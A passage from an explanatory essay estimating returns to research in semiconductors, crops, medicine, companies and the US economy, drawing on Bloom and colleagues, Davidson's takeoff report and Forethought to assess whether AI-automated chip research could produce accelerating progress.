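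This is a serious problem if the fall in prices is itself the measure of progress, but less so for the productivity estimate. If Intel accepts a smaller margin and sells the same chips for 10% less, its revenue and the price index both fall by 10%, and real output doesn't change. Quality gains that the price index misses are the larger worry for r, and they make 2.5 more likely too low than too high as a measure of the industry's productivity.

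### How the unit changes the return

Better price data would narrow the gap between 2.5 and 5 only by chance, because the two figures measure returns in different units. Suppose that some useful output B rises with the technology as B = A^k. A 1% increase in A then raises B by k%, so the growth rate of B is k times that of A. Putting this into the law of motion gives:

growth rate of B = k × θ × B^(−β/k) × I^λ

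The new constant, k × θ, does not affect the return. λ stays the same, but β becomes β/k, so r becomes k × λ/β. Changing the unit from A to A^k therefore multiplies the return by k.

If the density-based return is 5 and useful output rises with the 0.2 power of density, one doubling of research effort eventually produces five doublings of density, a 32-fold increase. The 0.2 power of 32 is 2, so useful output doubles once, a return of 1. Both returns describe the same engineers, budgets and chips. Research productivity also falls at the same annual rate under both measures, because β is five times as large for useful output while growth is a fifth as fast.

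The chip industry's productivity grew at about 0.4 times the rate of density. Multiplying the density-based return of 5.1 by 0.4 gives 2.1, the same as the plain ratio above. Most of the difference between the two ends of the range therefore comes from measuring productivity at one end and density at the other. This means 2.5 and 5 are not pessimistic and optimistic estimates of the same quantity, and averaging them to get 3.75 would be a mistake.

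A constant k is a simplification. Nintil notes that transistor count kept rising exponentially while other measures of chip progress slowed. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again*, a blog post on declining research productivity, also describes a slowdown in the growth of computing power. If performance at first doubled as often as density and later only a third as often, a constant density-based return of 5 would correspond to a performance-based return that fell from 5 to about 1.7. Byrne and colleagues maintain that microprocessor performance continued to improve rapidly, so estimating a performance-based return requires first defining performance.

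The threshold of 1 assumes that A measures research capacity, so a density-based return needs the same conversion before it can be compared with the threshold. If research capacity rises with the k-th power of density, a technology that does all its own research accelerates only when k times the density-based return exceeds 1. With a return of 5, k must be above 0.2. If research capacity instead rises with some power of the industry's productivity, a return of 2.5 requires that power to be above 0.4. The transistor counts and factory accounts don't measure either exponent. For research that runs on computers, computing per dollar is closer to the right unit, but it doesn't measure how much more research each extra calculation makes possible.

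## Computing per dollar: estimates from about 2 to 7

Computing per dollar is the amount of arithmetic a dollar of hardware buys, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If FLOP per dollar doubles, the same hardware budget can run twice as many copies of an AI system, so a return measured in this unit is easier to compare with the threshold of 1.

The best-known estimates come from Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which examines how quickly AI might go from automating some work to automating nearly all of it. Davidson estimated a return of about 7 over the long run and about 5 for recent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI systems run on. Other assumptions about the same history give a return of about 2.

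### Davidson's calculation

Davidson used Bloom and colleagues' narrow measure of semiconductor research spending, which applies the patent share to every firm, and included the equipment makers. He extended the series beyond 2015 at its recent growth rate and adjusted it for inflation. He took computing per dollar for 1970, 2008 and 2018 from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast of AI timelines, and also used Epoch AI's price data for GPUs. He then divided the growth rate of computing per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research spending.

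| Period | Return r | Growth of computing per dollar per year | Growth of cumulative spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 1970–2018 (both periods together) | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

These rates compound continuously. From 1970 to 2018, computing per dollar doubled about 37 times, or roughly 11 orders of magnitude, while cumulative research spending rose about 44-fold.

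The GPU estimate is based on a much smaller increase in research spending. Over those 16 years, computing per dollar rose 88-fold, but cumulative spending rose only 2.4-fold, or 1.25 doublings. If cumulative spending had actually tripled, r would be 4.1. Davidson used 5.2 as his median for the current return, and called the numbers in this part of his report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

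He also measured research effort in dollars rather than researchers. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by the skilled wage, which has tended to rise faster than inflation, so their method gives slower growth in research effort. If real graduate pay rose by 1% a year, the growth of GPU research effort would fall from 5.4% to about 4.4%, and r would rise to 6.4.

### Cumulative and yearly spending

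Davidson's r, like Forethought's, is based on cumulative research, so with λ set to 1 it doesn't depend on balanced growth. The ratio based on yearly spending depends on balanced growth, which chips have not had recently. Yearly spending grew about 10% a year at first but only about 4% a year between 2000 and 2020. Dividing the GPU growth rate by 4% gives a return of 7 instead of 5.2.

The choice also affects forecasts. Davidson expected that once governments and companies recognised the economic potential of AI, yearly spending on chip research might grow by 17% a year. At a return of 5.2, computing per dollar would eventually grow by 88% a year, doubling about every nine months. But cumulative spending responds slowly because it already includes decades of earlier research.

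Suppose that yearly and cumulative spending have both been growing by 5% a year, and yearly spending then starts growing by 17% a year. Cumulative spending is growing by only about 8% a year after five years, 12% after ten and 16% after twenty. With r at 5.2, computing per dollar grows by 26% a year at the start and by about 61% a year after ten years. Davidson therefore put the lag at more than a decade. He thought his model might overstate the lag, since a sudden jump in the level of spending would shorten it.

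Slower growth in cumulative spending explains only part of the slowdown in chips. If r had stayed at 7.1 after 2008, computing per dollar would have grown 38% a year with spending growth of 5.4%. It actually grew 23% a year for hardware in general and 28% for GPUs, so either the return fell or the simple calculation leaves something out.

### Progress that research did not cause

Davidson and Daniel Eth later warned, in Forethought's study of a software intelligence explosion, that these estimates might be too high because they attribute every improvement in computing per dollar to research spending. Chips also became cheaper because factory workers got better at their jobs and larger production runs spread fixed costs over more chips. If these two causes produced a quarter of the GPU gain, the return to research alone would be 3.9 instead of 5.2.

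Historical data are little help in choosing the right fraction. Transistor costs followed an experience curve for decades, meaning that they fell by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. But research spending was also rising exponentially, as Forethought acknowledges, so either production or research can account for the falling costs. The distinction matters for automated research, because AI systems that design chips without also expanding production would get little of the benefit of scale.

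Eth and Davidson were less worried about discoveries made outside the chip industry. Including outside research doesn't change the estimate if it grew at the same rate as the industry's own. They thought it unlikely that related fields had grown much faster than semiconductor research, and concluded that the estimates were somewhat optimistic but still usable.

It is also hard to decide which research to count. Davidson's forecasting model starts from about $80 billion of semiconductor research in 2022. He noted that all computing and electronics research came to perhaps $400 billion, and that chips depend on this wider work over long periods. Over short periods, the relevant research may be much narrower, since companies can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI without inventing new ones.

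A narrower definition probably lowers r. Research spending at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, grew by 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. Dividing the 28% growth of GPU computing per dollar by 14% gives a return of 2. This estimate has the same flaw as the one based on Intel's spending alone, because Nvidia was growing from a small base and relied on its suppliers' research. TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, was increasing its research by only 4% to 5% a year. A return of 2 is therefore probably too low for the whole supply chain, but it shows how much the estimate depends on which companies' research is counted.

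### GATE and the effect of duplicated research

Epoch AI built a lower return into *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy. The model measures hardware efficiency in operations per year per dollar of hardware. An Nvidia H100 costing about $30,000 performs around 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^18 operations a year per dollar. GATE uses the Jones law of motion for hardware efficiency, with yearly research investment as the input.

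The model's default hardware parameters are quoted as λ = 0.14 and β = 0.0769, which give a return of 1.8. Such a low λ implies an extraordinary amount of duplication. Doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only about 10%, and having ten times as many would speed it up by 38%.

Davidson's data fit these parameters surprisingly well. The general law of motion, rearranged, gives:

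β = (λ × growth of yearly research − annual change in log growth of the technology) / growth of the technology

Between the midpoints of his 1970–2008 and 2006–2022 periods, the growth rate of computing per dollar fell from 61% to 28%, a proportional decline of about 3.1% a year. Over the same interval computing per dollar grew by roughly 52% a year on average. Yearly research spending grew by perhaps 6% a year, a rough midpoint between its early and recent rates. With λ = 1:

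β = (0.06 + 0.031) / 0.52 ≈ 0.175, and r ≈ 5.7

With λ = 0.14:

β = (0.0084 + 0.031) / 0.52 ≈ 0.076, and r ≈ 1.8

The same history can therefore support a return near 6 if λ is 1, or near 2 if λ is 0.14. In the first case, extra research was a major cause of the rapid progress. In the second, most of the progress would have happened without the growth in spending, so each doubling of effort contributed less.

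A few more years of data would not be enough to tell the two sets of parameters apart. If research spending stopped growing while computing per dollar was improving by 28% a year, the rate ten years later would be about 19% under the first set and 23% under the second. Price data could easily be too noisy to reveal a difference this small, especially if Nvidia's profit margins changed over the decade.

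Davidson mentioned duplication, but his main calculation leaves λ at 1, which is optimistic about chip research. A λ of 0.14 looks too pessimistic for an industry where separate teams can work on circuits, materials and manufacturing equipment at once. An intermediate λ of 0.5 gives a return of about 4.3 by the same method.

### After transistors stopped getting cheaper

Engineers commonly say the cost of a transistor levelled off around 2012. If so, later gains in computing per dollar must have come mainly from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. At the average GPU growth rate of 28% a year, computing per dollar would have risen about 16-fold between 2012 and 2022.

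Chip architecture can account for some of the improvement in computing per dollar. Designers can devote more of a chip to the matrix multiplications that neural networks need and less to functions that AI programs rarely use. Lower-precision arithmetic also helps, since multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes less circuitry than multiplying two 32-bit numbers. A price series that uses each chip's fastest number format includes the gain from lower precision, but one that always uses 32-bit speeds misses it.

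Davidson did not divide the GPU gain between these causes, but the division could change r considerably. The 88-fold improvement from 2006 to 2022 is about 6.5 doublings. Removing one doubling lowers r by 0.8, and removing three lowers it from 5.2 to 2.8. Designers can't halve the length of a number indefinitely, so a return that relied heavily on lower precision would be a poor guide to the future. Gains from better architecture may also run out as chips become fully specialised, though how soon is much less clear.

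Changes in price can also hide or exaggerate technical progress. If a manufacturer doubles the price of a chip while its production cost stays the same, the data will include one fewer doubling of computing per dollar. Davidson simplified his forecasts by treating computing per dollar as computing per chip, and set aside the possibility that a surge in demand would raise prices. *GATE* notes that data centres also need cooling, power supplies and fast connections between chips. Cheaper arithmetic on the chip therefore lowers only part of their cost.

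His data stop in 2022, before most of the boom in AI chips. If yearly research spending has grown by 15% a year since then, much faster than before, cumulative spending would have grown by only about 6.5% a year on average by 2026. If computing per dollar kept improving by 28% a year, the return r for those four years would be 4.3. Faster improvement in computing per dollar would raise this figure, and even faster growth in spending would lower it. But with so little growth in cumulative spending, four years are too few to establish a new value of r.

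### When AI systems design the chips

If AI systems took over chip research, better chips would let companies run more of these systems, which could then design still better chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this the chip-technology feedback loop. The loop covers research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes machines for printing chips, but does not require robots or new factories.

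Forethought gives the loop about a 65% chance of producing accelerating progress on its own. It starts from a historical return of about 5, then lowers it because AI systems would supply only the cognitive part of research and because chips are closer to their physical limits than before. After these reductions, it still expects more than one doubling of computing per dollar for each doubling of cognitive work. The 65% is a rough judgement that doesn't account for obstacles such as regulation or war.

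The reduction for cognitive work could be large, because chip researchers also need laboratories, trial production runs and expensive equipment. Forethought says that much of the growth in hardware research spending has gone to costlier experiments rather than more labour. Suppose effective research effort depends on cognitive work with an exponent of s and on everything else with an exponent of 1 − s. If only cognitive work grows, the return becomes s × r, so the loop accelerates when s is greater than 1/r.

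The table gives this minimum for four estimates. Its last column shows how much the loop would accelerate in the most favourable case, where AI systems do all the research, no step has a delay and r stays constant.

| Estimate | r | λ | Minimum s for acceleration | Length of a doubling after a 100-fold improvement, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 1 | 0.19 | 2% |
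| All hardware, 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 1 | 0.23 | 3% |
| GPUs, with Nvidia's spending growth | 2.0 | 1 | 0.50 | 10% |
| GATE parameters | 1.8 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 75% |

At a return of 5.2, the loop can accelerate even if cognitive work has an exponent of only a fifth. With the GATE parameters, the exponent must be more than a half, and the resulting acceleration is very mild. A loop with a return of 1.8 is well above the threshold but still takes about 16 doublings to become twice as fast. For chips, the dispute over λ may matter more than the dispute over r.

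The calculation also assumes that more thinking can substitute for missing experiments. This is plausible up to a point, since better simulations and better-chosen experiments save laboratory time. But if every new process needs a fixed number of trial runs, extra AI researchers will eventually spend their time waiting for results. Historical values of r cannot rule out this possibility.

Chip research can contribute to an acceleration even if its own loop is too weak to accelerate alone. Davidson's framework defines effective compute as software efficiency multiplied by physical compute, according to Coefficient Giving, the foundation that published his report. Doubling either one therefore doubles effective compute, and the returns to software and chip research add together when the same AI systems work on both. If the software return is 0.7, a return to cognitive work on chips above 0.3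 would be enough for acceleration. Forethought estimates a chance of about 75% that the two loops together accelerate.

### Delays in making chips

Better software can run on chips that companies already own, but better chips have to be manufactured first. Forethought estimates that training a leading AI model takes about three months, while bringing new technology into chip factories and printing enough new chips takes many months. Building more factories takes years.

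The delay varies with the kind of research. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design at once, because the design uses a manufacturing process that already exists. An improvement to ASML's machines affects chip production only after ASML builds the new machines and chip makers install them. Discoveries in basic materials science can take much longer to reach a product.

Even after production begins, new chips raise total computing only gradually. In one calculation, Davidson assumed that the world's stock of chips was twice its annual production. If production stays constant and every new chip is twice as good as the old ones, replacing half the stock in the first year raises total computing by 50%, and doubling it takes two years. Expanding production would double it sooner, but would require more factory capacity as well as better technology.

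These delays don't change r, but they limit how fast the feedback loop can run. The doubling times in the table would soon become shorter than the time needed to print the chips. Forethought therefore expects software to improve first and fastest, even if AI systems automate both kinds of research at the same time. It adds that more capable AI systems might find ways to shorten the manufacturing delays.

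### Room before physical limits

Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by about 2 orders of magnitude within the current paradigm and about 6 in total. The larger figure is for chips that approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might in principle allow further gains.

Six orders of magnitude is only about half of the improvement in computing per dollar between 1970 and 2018. At the recent GPU rate of 28% a year, the first 2 orders of magnitude would take about 16 years and all 6 about 49. However, Landauer's limit applies to energy use, while the historical returns are measured in computing per dollar. A chip could become cheaper to make without using less energy, so computing per dollar may have more or less room to improve than computing per unit of energy.

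The return must also reach zero at any true limit, where no amount of research can bring further improvement. Davidson's model lowers r as computing per dollar rises, but he did not investigate how much room the current paradigm had left. He noted that a new paradigm might bring faster progress.

The loop would stop accelerating well before it reached the limit. If r starts at 5.2 and falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude remaining, and cognitive work has an exponent of 0.5, the return to AI labour starts at 2.6. With 6 orders of magnitude available, the return falls below 1 after about 3.7 of them, a 5,000-fold improvement. With only the 2 orders of magnitude in the current paradigm, it falls below 1 after a 17-fold improvement.

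## Crops, medicines and the whole economy: returns below 1

Doubling the research effort on American crops, or across the American economy, has historically improved the technology by much less than a factor of two. Bloom and colleagues applied their accounting to crops, medicine, a large sample of companies and the whole economy. In many of these cases, research productivity fell about as fast each year as it did in chips, but the technology improved far more slowly.

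### The American economy since the 1930s

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measured progress as the average growth of total factor productivity in each decade. Their input was national investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. They divided this investment by the skilled wage to measure research effort, which rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year. Productivity growth nearly halved over the same period, so research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year.

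The 2017 working paper put β for the economy at 3.4, which gives a return of 0.29. Figures in the appendix to the 2020 article imply a β of 3.1 and a return of 0.32. At a return of 0.32, doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25%, and doubling that level takes eight to nine times the effort.

Other reasonable assumptions leave the return well below 1. The two alternative wage series raise it to about 0.4, and setting λ at 0.5 lowers it to about 0.28. Counting foreign research doesn't bring it close to 1 either. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold after 1981. Even if the relevant research effort grew by only 3% a year, productivity growth of 1.5% would give a return of 0.5.

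Erdil and colleagues warn that adding research data to the model often doesn't significantly improve its fit to the growth of technology. In those cases, the data can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean extra research has no effect.

### Crop yields and farm productivity

Matt Clancy, who writes about the economics of innovation, points out that farming suits this kind of study because its products have barely changed for decades. Bloom and colleagues measured progress in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by the average harvest per acre planted. They smoothed out the effects of weather and used the growth of yields over the following five years. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year.

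The input for each crop is the sum of public and private American research spending on it. A narrow version counts only research on seeds, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. A broad version adds research on crop protection, including herbicides and pesticides. Between 1969 and 2009, research effort on corn rose 23-fold by the narrow count and 5.3-fold by the broad one. The corresponding returns are 0.14 and 0.22.

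Cotton is the exception, because its research productivity rose 1.3% a year while broad research effort grew only 1.7-fold in 40 years. This gives a β of −0.9, which would mean that ideas for improving cotton were getting easier to find and that a fixed number of researchers could produce accelerating growth. The narrow count of research effort, applied to the same harvests, gives a β of 2.5 and a return of 0.4. Broad effort grew so little that errors in measuring it, or a run of good harvests, could easily change the sign of β.

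The return for overall farm productivity is similar to the returns for individual crops, at about 0.45 with American research as the input and 0.30 with research worldwide.

### New drugs and years of life

Medical progress is harder to express as a growth rate. American life expectancy at birth has risen roughly linearly since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured medical output in absolute amounts, either new drugs approved or years of life saved.

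The number of new drugs that American regulators approved each year showed little trend between 1970 and 2015, while drug companies' research effort rose 9-fold, or about 5% a year. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2015. Counting drugs gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one, so Bloom and colleagues also studied deaths from cancer and heart disease.

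"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the years of life saved by multiplying three numbers: the share of deaths that a disease causes, the years a victim loses on average, and the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. Good figures for research spending by disease were not available, so the paper measures research by the number of scientific papers or the number reporting clinical trials. For all cancers between 1975 and 2006, research productivity fell by 0.6% a year when research is measured by papers, but by 5.1% a year when it is measured by trials.

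Research productivity for cancer also rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. In 1985, each published trial came with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one year in 2006. Ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder, and a single constant β can't describe both stages.

Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine because its value would depend on arbitrary units. The law of motion requires a quantity that grows exponentially when research effort does. Life expectancy grows in a straight line, so one could use its exponential. That exponential grows by 18% a year if life expectancy is measured in years, but by 1.8% a year if it is measured in decades. If research effort grew by 6% a year, the same medical progress would give a return of 3 using years or 0.3 using decades.

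### Company sales and stock market value

To check whether their case studies were typical, Bloom and colleagues studied publicly traded American companies. They measured research output as growth in a company's sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, and research effort as its research spending divided by the skilled wage. Among 469 companies they could follow over three decades, research effort grew by 6.7% a year and research productivity, based on sales growth, fell by 11.1% a year.

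The returns here are much closer to 1, ranging from about 0.6 for employment to 1.1 for market value. But a company can increase its sales by taking customers from a rival, without advancing technology as a whole. Young companies also tend to grow quickly and then slow as they mature, so their research productivity would appear to fall even if ideas were no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues kept only decades in which a company's output grew, reasoning that innovation does not make companies shrink. When they relaxed this rule, research productivity still fell by about 9% to 10% a year.

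### How chips compare

The table compares these cases with the two estimates for semiconductors. The returns are calculated from β with λ set to 1. For farm productivity, as for the chip industry, β is calculated after removing the extra percentage point of wage growth in the appendix. A dash means that Bloom and colleagues give no figure or that the calculation has no useful answer.

| Case | Growth of effort per year | Fall in research productivity per year | β | Return r |
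|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor count, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| Chip industry productivity, 1975–2011 | – | 5.6% | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| American economy, 1930–2015 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Farm productivity, American research, 1970–2007 | – | 3.7% | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Farm productivity, world research, 1980–2010 | – | 5.5% | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| Corn, seed research, 1969–2009 | 7.8% | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
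| Corn, with crop protection | 4.2% | 6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 7.9% | 7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 5.0% | 4.4% | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Cotton, seed research | 5.9% | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1.3% | −1.3% (a rise) | −0.9 | – |
| Wheat, seed research | 4.5% | 6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1.7% | 3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
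| New drugs, 1970–2015 | about 5% | 3.5% | – | – |
| All cancers, papers, 1975–2006 | 4.0% | 0.6% | – | – |
| All cancers, clinical trials | 8.5% | 5.1% | – | – |
| Breast cancer, papers, 1975–2006 | 5.7% | 6.8% | – | – |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 9.0% | 10.1% | – | – |
| Heart disease, papers, 1968–2011 | 3.6% | 3.7% | – | – |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 7.1% | 7.2% | – | – |
| Companies, sales, three decades | 6.7% | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
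| Companies, market value | 5.6% | 9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Companies, employment | 6.9% | 14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Companies, sales per worker | 2.4% | 4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Research productivity fell at similar rates for transistor count and the whole economy, but transistor count grew by 35% a year, while the economy's productivity grew by less than 2%. The return for transistor count is therefore about 16 times as high as the return for the economy.

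Research effort grew faster for corn seeds than for chips, yet each doubling of effort eventually raises corn yields by only about 10%, compared with a more than 30-fold increase in transistor count for chips.

The measured return depends on the unit of output, and bushels per acre and transistors per chip are not comparable units. Productivity is a fairer basis for comparison because it measures output per unit of input in every industry. On that basis, the chip industry's return is about eight times the economy's and between five and eight times farming's. The choice of unit also can't plausibly explain the gap with corn. Corn's return would rise from 0.22 to 2.5 only if a field's useful output increased with about the 11th power of its yield.

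### Growth by constant amounts

Guzey and colleagues object that most of these technologies never grew exponentially; of the main cases, only transistor count did. Crop yields rose by roughly the same number of bushels or pounds each year, and American productivity followed a nearly straight line between 1950 and 2014. Guzey and colleagues also think it is inconsistent to count medical ideas as fixed amounts and crop ideas as percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the 2017 paper, similarly asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

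Bloom and colleagues defend measuring progress in percentage terms because exponential growth is what raises living standards. Their finding that research productivity has fallen also holds up fairly well for crops and the whole economy if each idea adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, though for chips the result reverses. American productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so a 41-fold fall in percentage growth per researcher becomes a fall of about 13-fold in the absolute gain per researcher. For research on corn seeds, a 52-fold fall becomes a fall of nearly 30-fold.

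The law of motion leads to the same conclusion. If each researcher always added the same absolute amount to a technology, β would be 1, and with λ at 1 the return would also be 1. The estimates of β for the economy and for nearly all the crops are far above 1. If a technology grows linearly while research effort grows exponentially, its percentage growth rate and measured return both shrink towards zero. Additive growth outside the chip industry would therefore make chips look more exceptional.

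### Whether productivity measures technology

A more damaging criticism is that total factor productivity is a poor measure of innovation. Guzey and colleagues point out that American productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. In those years the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Free products such as Wikipedia can reduce measured output when they replace something people used to buy.

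If productivity statistics miss much of the progress, the economy's true return is higher than 0.32. But for the return to reach 1, technology would have had to grow about as fast as research effort, at 4.3% a year, which is nearly three times the measured rate. To match the chip industry's return of 2.5, it would have had to grow by almost 11% a year.

Other errors make the estimated return too high. Erdil and colleagues note that productivity can rise without any new technology when an economy puts its workers and capital to better use. Excluding these gains reduces the growth attributed to research and so lowers the estimated return.

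Growiec, McAdam and Muck (2023) ask how the results would change if research equipment were counted as capital. Bloom and colleagues divide all research spending by wages, which treats money spent on computers as if it hired people. If computers became cheaper relative to wages, real research input grew faster than Bloom and colleagues estimate, and the economy's return is below 0.32.

### Delays and wear in farm research

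In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) use evidence from American farming to dispute the claim that research productivity is falling. They object that Bloom and colleagues compare productivity growth with the number of researchers at about the same time. But farm research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years and gradually loses its value.

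This matters for judging whether researchers in a particular decade did well, but it has less effect on r. When research effort grows steadily, a delay makes little difference, as in the chip estimates. Knowledge wearing out also makes little difference, because the stock of knowledge still ends up growing at the same rate as the effort. Alston and Pardey's objection would change r substantially only if research effort grew much faster in some decades than in others.

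Clancy's review of other research on agriculture, in a collection of essays from the OECD, broadly supports Bloom and colleagues' conclusion that growth in yields has required much more research.

### Which technologies got into the sample

Bloom and colleagues looked at many more technologies than they reported. For each one they needed a measure of progress and a matching record of the research behind it, which most candidates lacked. They gave up on the price of light, for example, because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and they didn't know how to add up the research behind them.

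This requirement favours technologies that keep the same form for decades and have an identifiable group of researchers. It excludes technologies that improve by borrowing from many fields, and some of those technologies may have had high returns. The sample therefore shows that research returns for chips differ from those for four crops and from the economy-wide average, but not how rare such a return is among all technologies.

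The economy-wide average can hide a few fast-improving industries. If an industry produces 1% of the economy's output and its productivity grows by 14% a year, it adds about 0.14 percentage points to overall growth. Three such industries would add about 0.4 points, so total growth could still be 1.5% if everything else improved slowly.

Averages are more useful for judging whether new fields make up for falling research productivity in old ones. Bloom and colleagues considered the possibility that research gets harder within each product line while inventors keep opening new ones. If the new lines were enough to offset the decline, research productivity for the whole economy would be stable, but it fell 41-fold. They acknowledge that this reasoning would fail if the number of people inventing new product lines had stayed constant while all the growth in research went into improving existing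 products, but they think this unlikely in an economy with a growing population.

Nintil accepts the numbers but is less pessimistic about them. It argues that the trends look much the same throughout the period, so the data give no sign that something went wrong with science at a particular point, and that perhaps economists were wrong to expect constant growth from a constant number of researchers. It adds that a later study by Boeing and Hünermund found the same pattern among companies in Germany and China. A stable return of about 0.3 fits this reading well, since it means the economy has always needed rapidly growing research to make steady progress.

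### Rising returns for manufacturers

The most direct challenge is *The Rising Returns to R&D*, in which Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used confidential US Census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, including many small firms that stock market data leave out. They estimated how much a firm's output rises when its accumulated research rises by 1% and its other inputs stay fixed. This elasticity increased substantially over the period. The extra output from another dollar of accumulated research roughly doubled, whether they assumed that research loses 10% or 30% of its value each year.

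They also ask why companies would keep expanding their research if its productivity were falling by 8% to 10% a year. One answer is that an idea's value can grow along with its cost. A 1% improvement is worth ten times as much to a company with ten times the sales. Bloom and colleagues give a similar explanation for chips, where demand grew fast enough to justify increasingly expensive research.

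The elasticity Ando and colleagues estimate is closely related to r. In the law of motion, a permanent 1% rise in research effort eventually raises the level of the technology by r%. If the elasticity rose at many individual firms, we might expect the economy's r to have risen too.

Their own explanation shows why it may not have. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research both fell, which should have lowered the return on the last dollar spent. They infer that research loses its value faster because rivals replace one another's products more quickly. VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet for personal computers, faced more than 18 rivals before Lotus displaced it. Lotus earned a large return on its research, but part of that return came from sales VisiCalc lost. A firm's elasticity includes sales taken from competitors, while the economy's return includes only the improvement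 in the product.

The finding is therefore good evidence that company researchers have not become ineffective, but much weaker evidence that r for the whole economy is higher than 0.32. Ando and colleagues start from the fact that productivity growth stagnated while research grew strongly. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that established companies may have shifted towards defensive research, which protects their market position. Such research can be profitable for the company that funds it and still add little to the technology.

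## What made chip research so productive

In the Jones law of motion, a cause of fast progress raises the return r only if it lowers β, so that ideas get harder to find more slowly, or raises λ, so that researchers duplicate less of one another's work. Growing demand can speed up progress for decades by funding more research, without changing β or λ. If an input is missing from the research series, its contribution is counted as part of research's, and the measured return is too high. The explanations proposed for the chip industry include examples of all three.

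### Smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy

For much of the industry's history, making a transistor smaller also made it faster and cut the energy it used. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) gave the rules for shrinking the kind of transistor that processors use. Engineers divide every dimension and voltage by the same factor, and multiply the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct by that factor. This keeps the electric field inside the transistor at the same strength, so the small device behaves like the large one. Dennard and colleagues tested the rules on transistors scaled down by a factor of five, and their measured curves, once rescaled, closely matched those of the larger devices.

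The table shows what happens when engineers halve every dimension. The middle column follows Dennard's rules, and the last column keeps the old voltage and clock speed.

| Quantity | Voltage halved, clock speed doubled | Voltage and clock speed unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the same area | 4 times | 4 times |
| Capacitance (charge needed per volt) | half | half |
| Energy per switch | one eighth | half |
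| Power per transistor | one quarter | half |
| Heat per unit of area | unchanged | doubled |
| Switches per second in the same area, with no extra heat | 8 times | 2 times |

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) explains that energy per switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Halving both therefore cuts the energy to an eighth. If only the capacitance halves, four times as many transistors give off twice the heat, and a chip that can't shed more heat than before must leave half of them idle at any moment.

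This changes the return for computing even if each shrink takes the same amount of research. Suppose density has a return of 5, all of it from smaller transistors. One doubling of research effort then halves the width of a transistor 2.5 times. Under Dennard's rules, each halving gives three doublings of switches per second, so the return measured in switches per second is 7.5. With the voltage fixed and no better cooling, each halving gives one doubling, so the return is 2.5.

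### When Dennard's rules broke down

The industry came close to following the rules for only about a decade, and even then heat per unit of area kept rising. Supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s. They then fell roughly in step with transistor size until the early 2000s, according to *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019), a review of three decades of microprocessor data.

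Voltages stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor that is switched off still lets a little current through, and this current rises exponentially as engineers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Dennard and colleagues had pointed out in 1974 that this behaviour doesn't scale unless the absolute temperature is reduced along with the dimensions. A chip with transistors half as wide would have had to run at about −120°C.

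Clock speeds stalled around 2003 and 2004. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2017) found that Intel's desktop processors improved by about 58% a year on a standard test of integer arithmetic from 1995 to 2000, but by only 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. Designers put several processors on each chip instead of a single faster one, which helps only if programmers can divide the work among them.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without these rules, chips with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. That seems too strong, because density kept nearly doubling every two years for well over a decade after voltages levelled off. Chip makers controlled the heat by holding down clock speeds and redesigning their circuits. Dennard's rules therefore explain the high return for computing better than they explain the return of about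 5 for transistor count.

### Larger chips and tighter packing

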